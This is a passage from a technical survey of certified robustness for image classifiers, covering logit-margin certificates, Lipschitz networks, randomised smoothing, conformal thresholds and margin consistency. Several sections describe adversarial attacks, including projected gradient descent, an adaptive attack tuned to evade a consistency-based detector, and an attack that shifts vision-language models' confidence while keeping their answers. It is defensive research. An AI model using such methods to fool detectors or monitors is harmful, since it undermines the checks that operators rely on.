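The bounds in the previous section fail when new inputs come from a different source, because they use a sample to estimate an error rate. A guarantee that one particular decision will not flip follows from the model's arithmetic rather than from a sample, so it can hold for a photograph from an unfamiliar camera as well as for one from the training set. It requires a limit on how far the logits can move. Searching for a flip and not finding one doesn't establish this limit because, as Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, a failed search does not prove that there was nothing to find.

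### How far the logits must move

Suppose something changes a model's logits from z to z + Δ, where Δ lists the change for each class. The cause may be a change to the input, to the weights or to the rounding, and the logits may belong to classes or to a language model's tokens. Write γ for the logit margin before the change and ‖Δ‖ for the length of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip requires

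γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

The proof takes five steps:

1. Let a be the original top class and b the class that replaces it. After the change, b's logit is at least as large as a's, so z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a.
2. Rearranging gives z_a − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a. The lead of a over any rival is at least γ, so γ ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a.
3. That difference is at most |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|.
4. For any two numbers, (|Δ_a| + |Δ_b|)² ≤ 2(Δ_a² + Δ_b²), because the right side minus the left is (|Δ_a| − |Δ_b|)², which can't be negative. Hence |Δ_a| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²).
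5. The length ‖Δ‖ includes these two changes and those of all other classes, so it is at least √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²).

The photograph with logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for fox has a margin of 1.5. If the cat logit falls by 0.6 and the dog logit rises by 0.8, the length of the change is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0. Since √2 × 1.0 is about 1.41, which is less than 1.5, a change of this length cannot flip the decision. The new logits are 3.4 for cat and 3.3 for dog, so the decision is still "cat", with a margin of 0.1.

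No constant smaller than √2 would work. If "cat" falls by 0.75 and "dog" rises by 0.75, they tie at 3.25, and √2 times the length of the change is exactly 1.5, the original margin. A margin larger than √2 times the length of the change rules out a flip, but a smaller margin does not mean that one will happen. For example, adding 10 to every logit gives a change of length 17.3 but does not change the decision.

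### From logits to inputs

To measure Δ, one has to run the model on the changed input, and by then the new decision is already known. A useful guarantee must limit Δ in advance. A Lipschitz constant does this. It is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d moves the logits by a distance of at most L·d. If the input changes by δ, then ‖Δ‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖, and a flip requires γ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖. No change smaller than

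radius = γ / (√2 · L)

can therefore flip the decision. With a margin of 1.5 and L = 10, the radius is 1.5/14.14, or about 0.11. On colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change a single value by 27 steps out of 255, or 100 values by fewer than 3 steps each.

Such a provable radius, called a certificate, is a lower bound on the input margin. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) developed this certificate for large networks and also gave a version that treats the final layer separately. In that version, the radius is the feature-space margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers.

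A good value of L is hard to find. Any number above the true constant gives a valid certificate, but if the number is far too large, the certified radius is close to zero. Multiplying the spectral norms of the layers takes little computation, but this is the same product that weakened the generalisation bounds in the previous section. In a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and his co-authors estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the true constant. The median certified radius was 0.012.

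The problem is much worse in larger networks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lists Lipschitz bounds for an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The bounds range from about 52,500 to 195,600, depending on the training method. Even with the lowest bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.00013, which is smaller than a single step in one colour value.

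Loose bounds are only part of the explanation, because ordinary networks are also sensitive to small changes in their input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin started at 10.2 and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. This margin was thirty times smaller, but it guaranteed the decision over more than three times the distance at which the first network's decision changed.

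### Networks built to have a small L

For the radius to be large, the network has to learn large margins while its sensitivity L stays low. Rescaling the logits does not enlarge the radius, because it changes the margin and L by the same factor.

Designers usually limit each layer's constant to 1, which keeps the product at most 1. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. This makes the product a much more accurate estimate, since no layer shrinks what another has stretched. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to enforce the limit. Training can penalise weights that are not orthogonal, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal, so the limit is not strict. A formula can convert unrestricted parameters into suitable weights. The training algorithm can also be restricted to moving from one orthogonal matrix to another.

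The training objective must then reward large margins. Tsuzuku and his co-authors added √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one during training, so the correct class had the largest logit only if the input's certified radius was at least c. In their small network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, an attack on the ordinary version of the network changed its decisions at a median distance of 0.97.

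Training a network to provide such guarantees lowers its accuracy. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives the same output for every input, which is stable but useless. On photographs of house numbers, a larger network trained this way was 96.4% accurate, compared with 98.3% for ordinary training. A variant with a median certified radius above 0.08 was only 86% accurate.

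More recent designs have reduced this drawback. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of up to two billion parameters with L = 1. These networks do not use attention, the central operation of transformers, which include nearly all large language models. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its sensitivity has no upper limit. Researchers have designed modified versions with a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

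A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. A common algorithm for spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. If the true L is 10 and the program reports 8, the photograph with a margin of 1.5 gets a radius of 0.13 instead of 0.11. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited flaws in one published certifier to certify 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although more of the images had adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed.

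### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, randomised smoothing, needs no bound on the network's sensitivity. It turns any classifier into a new one that makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move without changing the outcome of this vote. If the top class wins a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up wins p_B, the certified radius is

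R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With a vote of 99% to 1%, the radius would be 1.16.

The formula works because moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change abruptly. Among all classifiers that give "cat" 90% of the vote, the least stable one has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, moving the input by a distance d reduces the share for "cat" to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 0.5, the share is 61% at a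 distance of 0.5 and reaches 50% at 0.64. Cohen and his co-authors proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone.

Brau and colleagues explain that this is another form of the Lipschitz certificate. After smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the votes can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any original network. The gap between two such values can therefore change by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by this rate gives R. The gap is a margin between votes under noise and does not depend on the original network's confidence on the clean image.

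Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling. Cohen and his co-authors used 100 noisy copies to choose a candidate class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its share. The procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of returning an invalid radius and took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on their hardware.

Sampling also limits how large the radius can be. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on the share is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows this effect on handwritten digits. At σ = 0.25, standard smoothing certified 69% of the images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0. A larger σ raises the maximum radius, but the added noise hides details that the classifier needs.

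The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a given size. The table compares the original smoothing results to those for the 2026 networks with L = 1. Each ImageNet row for the 2026 networks comes from a separately trained model.

| Method | Images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
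|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Network with L = 1, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Network with L = 1, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Network with L = 1, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
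| Network with L = 1, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing certified more images in 2019 than the 2026 network did. But the newer network needs only one run per image, and its certificates have no built-in chance of failure.

Smoothing has improved too. Some later versions use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying each copy. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to handle the noise in a single step. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.3% higher on average than that of the diffusion methods, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports larger gains, including 81% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the absolute changes to the image add up to at most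 3. The method calculates the effect of the noise using a linear approximation of the network, so the reliability of these figures depends on how accurate that approximation is.

### A threshold set from unlabelled data

All these radii are small compared with everyday changes to an image. Kalita and Singh measured how far six mild changes moved photographs at the network's input. Rotating pictures of landscapes and buildings by two degrees moved them by an average distance of 50.9, and brightening them by 10% moved them by 18.1, while the largest radius in the table is 3. But the rotation flipped only 5.2% of their convolutional networks' decisions, and the brightening flipped 1.2%. A certified radius has to allow for the most damaging change of a given size, and a slight rotation does far less damage than that.

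Their own certificate covers a fixed list of changes instead of every change within a radius. The list consists of the rotation, the brightening, slight noise, higher contrast, slight blur and JPEG compression. The method measures how far these changes move the logits of typical images and sets a threshold for the margin accordingly:

1. Take a set of calibration images, which need no labels. Apply all six changes to each one and record the largest resulting value of √2·‖Δ‖.
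2. Sort these values. With 1,000 images and an error level of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest.
3. Certify a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold. This takes one run of the model, because there is no need to apply the changes to the new image.

The flip inequality implies that one of the changes can flip a certified image only if the image's value of √2·‖Δ‖ is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the threshold. The value would then be among the 50 largest of 1,001. If the new image is as likely as any calibration image to have any given rank, the probability of this is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. Methods that derive guarantees from ranks in this way are called conformal.

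Kalita and Singh tested the certificate on 28 image classifiers across four datasets, with three runs each. At the 5% level, it certified an average of 23.2% of the images over the 84 runs. The guarantee held in every run: on average, 0.02% of images were both certified and flipped by one of the changes, and the highest share in any run was 0.3%. The method is conservative because √2·‖Δ‖ counts every movement of the logits as if it favoured the strongest rival.

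The 5% is a share of all images, not of the certified ones, so the guarantee is weak when few images pass. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the certificate covered only 1.2% of images, and the guarantee would have held even if all of them had flipped. For transformers on another set of everyday photographs, where margins were large relative to the movement of the logits, it covered 63.5%. The measured flip rate among certified images, about one in a thousand across all runs, is stronger evidence that their decisions are stable.

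The rank argument holds only if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, but a distribution shift generally breaks it. The six changes might move the logits of foggy photographs much further than those of clear ones, and a threshold set on clear photographs would then be too low.

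Kalita and Singh applied thresholds from clean CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones. The certificate covered only 0.02% to 0.8% of the corrupted images, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of the clean images in the same runs. No decision changed on the certified images, but there were so few of them that this is encouraging but weak evidence. In this test the shift mostly made the certificate useless rather than unsafe, because fewer images had margins above the threshold. An operator could restore the guarantee by recalibrating on unlabelled images from the new source, as long as that source then stays the same.

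### Certified decisions that are wrong

None of these certificates depends on the correct label. In the earlier example of the manufacturer that swaps two colours, a certificate with a radius of 0.8 is valid for every decision after the swap, even though every decision is wrong.

Stable errors also occur in practice, as with the retinal scans from the first section. One of Kalita and Singh's networks recognised only 12% of the scans that showed drusen (deposits under the retina). Its wrong predictions on these scans were as stable under the six changes as its other predictions.

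A guarantee about errors therefore needs an assumption about labels as well as a limit on sensitivity. Gokavarapu and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a model's average loss, which measures how bad its predictions are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the old inputs can be turned into the new ones by moving them an average distance ρ, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the average loss on the new data is at most the old average plus ρ·K. With ρ = 0.1 and K = 0.5, it can rise by at most 0.05. With a K in the tens of thousands, like the Lipschitz bounds for the ImageNet network, the bound is uninformative unless the shift is tiny. The proof also assumes that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, and swapping the colours violates that assumption.

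## Does the logit margin show which inputs are open to attack?

The certificates in the previous section combine a margin with a limit on how fast the logits can change, but most networks have no useful limit of that kind. In networks with ordinary training, the logit margin alone does not show which decisions an attacker could flip. It ranks inputs by vulnerability quite accurately in many networks trained to resist attacks, but it does not show whether their decisions are correct.

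### Why a large lead can disappear quickly

An input's distance from the decision boundary depends on the top class's lead, or logit margin, and on how fast that margin shrinks as the input changes. Suppose one photograph has a logit margin of 10 that shrinks by 200 per unit of distance, and another has a margin of 1 that shrinks by 5. Although the first photograph's logit margin is ten times larger, it is only 0.05 from the boundary, while the second is 0.2 away.

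In a real network, the lead changes faster around some inputs than others, so Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, use a local version of the Lipschitz bound from the previous section. They divide the lead by the fastest rate at which it can change within a chosen distance of the input. The result, capped at that distance, is a lower limit on the input margin.

An attack can reduce the logit margin very quickly because an image contains so many numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and the margin changes by 0.1 per unit of change in any one value. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction reduces the margin by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the margin by only about 0.17, so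 a network can be very stable under noise and still fail under attack.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use this calculation to look for weak points. Their score is

m − ε · ‖∇m‖₁,

where m is the correct label's lead over its strongest rival, ε is the largest change the attacker may make to a colour value, and ‖∇m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute rates of change over all the colour values. With a lead of 9, the photograph in the example scores 9 − 9.6 = −0.6, which suggests that an attack would succeed.

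Researchers still dispute why networks become so sensitive. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including the large number of input values, overfitting and units that behave linearly over short distances. Ordinary training may also move the boundary closer to most examples. As Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the smallest distance from any example to the boundary grew, as theory predicts, but the average distance fell. They found the same pattern in neural networks on CIFAR-10, where they could only estimate the distances by sampling gradients.

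### How attacks produce confident errors

An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how a small change to each colour value would affect the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack method, repeats this calculation. Each time, it moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label, then brings back any value that has moved further than the attack budget allows. A budget of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

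The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is 0.69 when the correct label ties with one other class at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when the correct label's probability falls to 0.01. An attack that maximizes this loss can therefore keep increasing it after the decision has flipped. The probability removed from the correct label shifts to other classes, often mostly to one of them, and the attack then ends with that class far in the lead.

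Other attacks look for the smallest change that flips the decision, so they stop at the boundary, where the top two classes nearly tie. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the logit margins of such inputs in 30 adversarially trained networks, and in 26 of them, 99% of the inputs had margins of about 0.17 or less. A rule that rejects small margins would catch these inputs but miss the confident errors from projected gradient descent. The attacker can choose either kind of input or something in between.

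Papers that seem to contradict this by reporting that attacks make the logit margin collapse are usually measuring the correct label's lead. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, found that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often pushed this lead below zero. A lead of −8 means that a wrong class is 8 ahead of the correct label, so the logit margin is 8 if the correct label is the runner-up.

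### Confidence and consistency on attacked images

Kalita and Singh tested whether confidence could separate clean images from attacked ones. They used 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks, with three runs per network. In each run, they attacked 500 test images with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives the AUROC, with clean images as the positive cases.

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
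|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Share of mild changes that keep the decision | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Distance from typical training features | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of features under mild changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to put the two groups in the wrong order. At a budget of 8/255, a randomly chosen attacked image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen clean image about 98% of the time. An operator who accepted the most confident predictions first would mostly accept attacked images.

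Reversing the rule so that it rejects very confident predictions would give an AUROC of about 0.98 against this attack, but only 0.63 at a budget of 2/255. An attacker who expected the reversed rule could also stop the attack as soon as the confidence looked normal.

The other scores in the table do not rely on the network's confidence on the original image. Three of them use the six mild changes from the previous section, such as a slight rotation, blur or JPEG compression. The consistency score averages two numbers: the share of these changes that keep the decision, and one minus the average change in confidence. An adversarial change depends on precise colour values, so smoothing the image can partly undo it. Kalita and Singh predicted before the test that consistency would do better than confidence and the logit margin, and it did in all 42 runs at every budget. Tracking how far the last-layer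 features moved worked better still. These checks need seven runs of the network per image instead of one, which made them 8 to 15 times slower in practice.

The attack in this test was not designed to evade the checks, so Kalita and Singh built a second one for an attacker who knows about the consistency score. It also raises the loss for the correct label, but subtracts a penalty when the new decision or its confidence shifts under the six mild changes. They ran it on four of the networks.

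With a budget of 4/255 and no penalty, the attack changed 98% of decisions, and the consistency score detected attacked images with an AUROC of 0.81. With a heavy penalty, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but the attack changed only 6% of decisions, so most of the attacked images that looked stable were ones whose decisions had not changed. A light penalty was more useful to the attacker, who still changed 70% of decisions while the AUROC fell to 0.67. At 8/255, the attack changed 86% of decisions with the light penalty and 9% with the heavy one, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.05 respectively.

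Even under this second attack, the consistency score ranked wrong predictions below right ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87. But Kalita and Singh tried only one form of the attack, with 20 steps, and they do not claim that their check is robust. Earlier detectors have often looked convincing until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

### What adversarial training changes

Detecting an image that someone has already attacked is a different task from finding clean images that someone could attack. The second task is almost pointless for ordinary networks, because nearly every image is open to attack and a score has few safe ones to separate out. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 that was 94.5% accurate on clean images and 0% under attack.

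Adversarial training attacks the training images and teaches the network to label the attacked versions correctly. After this training, the same 18-layer design was 74.0% accurate on clean images and 41.5% accurate under attack. Clean accuracy fell sharply, but only some decisions now fail under attack, so it is possible to test whether the margin predicts which ones.

Adversarial training also makes logit margins smaller. In the networks that Seguin and colleagues trained this way, the most common margins were close to zero, and the distribution was skewed, with a long tail of larger margins but few above five. With ordinary training, margins were much larger and more symmetrically distributed. Within the adversarially trained networks, images with large margins were much more likely to survive the attack, while in ordinary networks even a large margin gave no protection. Comparing the two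 kinds of network would instead link small margins with robustness, because adversarial training reduces margins while making networks more robust.

A plausible reason is that a large lead on the clean image does not help during adversarial training unless it survives the attack, so the network develops large leads only where they would survive. The small margins do not seem to cause the robustness. Researchers have tried to make networks robust by penalising large logits, but later studies questioned whether this works without also altering the training images. Seguin and colleagues think simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to produce a robust network.

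Ordinary and adversarially trained networks are also confident about different images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by confidence and counted those whose positions in two networks' rankings differed by more than half the length of the list. On average, 11.8% of images differed this much between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks tended to be most confident about objects on plain backgrounds. An operator can't use an ordinary network's margins to judge which of an adversarially trained network's decisions are safe.

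### Margin consistency

The logit margin is useful for finding inputs that are open to attack when the model has a property Ngnawé and colleagues call margin consistency. A model is margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin, their distance from the decision boundary. The two margins need not be proportional.

They proved that this property is both necessary and sufficient for a logit threshold to work perfectly. More precisely, a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack budget ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the inputs that an attacker could flip from those that are safe. The proof has two directions:

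1. **Consistency gives a threshold.** Among the inputs with input margins of at most ε, take the one with the largest input margin, and use its logit margin as the threshold. Every other vulnerable input is at least as close to the boundary, so its logit margin is no larger. Every safe input is further away, so its logit margin is above the threshold.
2. **Without consistency, some threshold fails.** Suppose input A has an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 3, while input B has an input margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 2. With a budget of 0.03, an attacker can flip A but not B. Any threshold high enough to flag A also flags B.

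Real networks can only approximate this property. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how closely they do so using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that the two margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and 0.8 means that the two margins put 90% of pairs in the same order.

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margins of 10,000 test images with an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, with no preset limit on its size. They measured the size of a change by the largest difference in any colour value. The attack may miss a smaller change that also works, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) stresses that robustness measured this way is only an estimate. To check their estimates, the team compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins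 above 8/255 with the accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

The study covered 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. In the table of results, the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of them (the text gives a maximum of 0.86). The logit margin identified, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98, images whose predicted class an attacker could change within 8/255. A threshold that caught 95% of these images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the safe ones. This is accurate enough to choose which images to check with a slower method, but it does not guarantee that the rest are safe.

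On CIFAR-10, the margin threshold that caught 95% of vulnerable images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0 across networks, so a developer has to choose it separately for each model. Attacking a few hundred images is enough to set it. With 500 attacked images, Ngnawé and colleagues could estimate a network's accuracy under attack on the whole test set, usually to within about two percentage points.

Two CIFAR-10 networks were much less consistent, with rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. The threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged about 83% of the safe ones. Using the exact feature-space margin raised the correlations only to 0.32 and 0.45, so substituting the logit margin for it did not cause most of the problem.

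For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network with five layers to predict the input margin from the last-layer features. They used 5,000 training images whose input margins they had already estimated, holding back 1,000 for validation. The table compares the small network's predictions with the logit margin.

| Network and score | Rank correlation | AUROC | Safe images flagged when catching 95% |
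|---|---|---|---|
| First network, logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| First network, learned score | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Second network, logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Second network, learned score | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The features of both networks therefore contained information about distance that the logit margin did not reflect. However, the learned score is less accurate than the logit margin in most of the other networks.

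These figures concern flipped predictions, not errors, and the test images came from the same source as the training images. Ngnawé and colleagues left shifted inputs and attacks designed to defeat the score to future work, so it remains unknown whether a threshold set on familiar images would work on unfamiliar ones.

### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

A limit on how fast a network's logit margin changes with its input does not guarantee that the network is margin-consistent. Suppose the margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. An input 0.1 from the boundary then has a margin of at most 1, and an input 0.3 from the boundary has a margin of at most 3. But their actual margins could be 0.9 and 0.5, in which case the input closer to the boundary would have the larger margin. To prevent this, the margin must shrink at a similar average rate on the way from each input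 to its nearest boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this happens when the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a common scale, at least in the direction of the boundary. They found that the input margin correlated with the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial version, and that this distance correlated with the logit margin. These correlations fit the explanation but do not prove it. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that very long training might destroy the property, because the features of each class can then converge towards a single point and lose the differences that reflect distance.

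A margin-consistent network need not be robust either. One CIFAR-100 network had a rank correlation of 0.83 but was 19% accurate under attack. The CIFAR-10 network with a correlation of 0.43 was 64% accurate under attack, the third-highest accuracy among the 19 networks. Robustness depends on the size of the input margins, while margin consistency depends only on whether the logit margins rank inputs in the same order as the input margins do.

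### Larger models and other attacks

The original study also included five ImageNet networks. On 1,000 images with a budget of 4/255, their rank correlations were between 0.63 and 0.78, and their AUROCs were between 0.91 and 0.96. For ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against attacks that limit the straight-line distance, the correlations were between 0.66 and 0.80. One of these ten networks was trained with the same method as the network with a correlation of 0.28 but had a correlation of 0.66, so the training method alone does not explain the low correlation.

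There is little independent evidence. Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. They report rank correlations between feature margins and logit margins of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. They did not attack the images to estimate input margins, so their work does not test whether the logit margin predicts vulnerability.

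Jung and Szyller come closer to such a test. They gave 1% of the training images the label of the strongest wrong class, trained a robust network on the altered data, and then tried to restore the original label with an attack of up to 8/255. They counted only the images whose false label the network had learned. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of those chosen for small margins, 64.3% of those chosen with the gradient-adjusted score, and 53.9% of those chosen at random. The apparent advantage of both scores over random choice is hard to interpret, because the network had learned 98% of the false labels in the gradient-adjusted group and only 23% in the other two, so the three figures describe differently selected images. The successful attacks on the random group also needed smaller changes on average.

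Developers use small margins to save computation. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes a method that attacks mainly the low-margin images in each training batch, on the assumption that these are the most vulnerable. For systems that detect people in images, *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) uses the gradient and curvature around the clean image to estimate how much computation an attacker would need to make the system miss a person. This estimate accounts for the model's sensitivity, which a margin at a single point does not measure.

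*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) tested attacks on models that combine images and text. The attacks added misleading text and other artefacts to an image. They succeeded up to 90% of the time and raised the models' confidence in the class the attacker wanted.

An attacker can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) demonstrated this on four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The attack searches for a slightly altered image that shifts the confidence score while every token of the answer keeps a fixed logit lead over its strongest competitor. It then generates the answer again and rejects the image if any token has changed. The attacker does not need to know which answers are correct, because the model's confidence on the original image is enough to decide whether to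 push the score up or down. A check for changed answers would therefore miss these images.

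## Do margins still single out the wrong predictions after a shift?

After a natural shift, such as a new camera or noisier images, wrong predictions usually still have smaller margins than right ones, but the tendency is often weaker. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, natural shifts aren't designed to mislead the model, so small margins are still somewhat useful as a warning. But in groups of inputs that the model mostly gets wrong, predictions with larger margins can be more likely to be wrong.

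Such a ranking is mainly used for selective prediction, in which the model abstains on some cases, and these often go to a person. To set the threshold for abstaining, a developer runs the model on a small labelled calibration set, scores each prediction and picks the threshold that gives the desired coverage or error rate. Gogulapati describes an algorithm by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv that guarantees the error rate by using a cautious upper limit instead of the measured rate. For example, 10 errors among 1,000 accepted predictions give a measured rate of 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.7%.

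A shift can undermine this procedure and its guarantee even if the ranking stays the same, because predictions with a given margin may be wrong 1% of the time before the shift and 10% after it. Most of the studies below try every threshold on the test data, so they measure how well a score ranks errors, not the error rate an operator would get with a threshold chosen in advance.

### How the scale of the logits changes the ranking

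Confidence and the logit margin can rank the same predictions differently. Write g₂ for the logit margin, g₃ for the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and so on. If we multiply all logits by a scale λ, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−λg₂) + exp(−λg₃) + …).

Suppose photograph A has gaps of 1.5 and 6, and photograph B has two gaps of 2. B has the larger margin at both values of λ, but A has the higher confidence at λ = 1 (0.82 against 0.79), and B has the higher confidence only at λ = 2 (0.965 against 0.953).

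Liang and colleagues prove that as λ grows, confidence approaches exp(−exp(−λg₂)), provided that no logits tie. This expression depends only on the logit margin and rises with it, so the ranking by confidence converges to the ranking by margin. The terms for lower-ranked classes become negligible because they shrink faster than the runner-up's. At λ = 10, the runner-up's term for photograph A is about 0.0000003, and the third class's term is smaller by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. Their lemma also covers two other scores computed from the probabilities, including the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

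At the other extreme, when λ is close to zero, each exponential is roughly 1 − λg, so confidence ranks inputs by their average gap over all classes. No scale between these extremes is uniquely correct. A developer can therefore make confidence look better or worse at catching errors by changing λ, without changing any decisions.

Liang and colleagues propose two scores that avoid this problem. They are the logit margin and the geometric margin from the first section, which is the gap between the two largest of the distances dᵢ = (wᵢ·h + bᵢ) / ‖wᵢ‖.

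### Where the margin beats confidence

Liang and colleagues tested these scores on trained classifiers, using mixtures of familiar and shifted inputs:

- **ImageNet-C** contains ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption. The test used the middle of its five severity levels.
- **OpenImage-O** contains 17,256 photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so every answer counts as an error.
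- **iWildCam** contains animal photographs from cameras in the wild, with 42,791 images from places that were not in the training data.
- **Amazon** contains product reviews, for which the model predicts one of five ratings. The shifted reviews come from new users.

The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, or average selective risk, as a percentage. The last two columns average only over coverage up to 10%, where the model answers just its highest-scoring inputs. The ImageNet results are for EVA, an image model with 88.8% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

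| Test inputs | Margin, all coverage | Confidence, all coverage | Margin, up to 10% | Confidence, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.39 | 3.38 | 0.16 | 3.20 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | 4.77 | 5.93 | 0.24 | 4.52 |
| ImageNet and OpenImage-O | 11.7 | 12.6 | 1.04 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet and both | 5.43 | 6.56 | 0.34 | 5.21 |
| iWildCam, familiar places | 10.2 | 10.0 | 1.63 | 1.45 |
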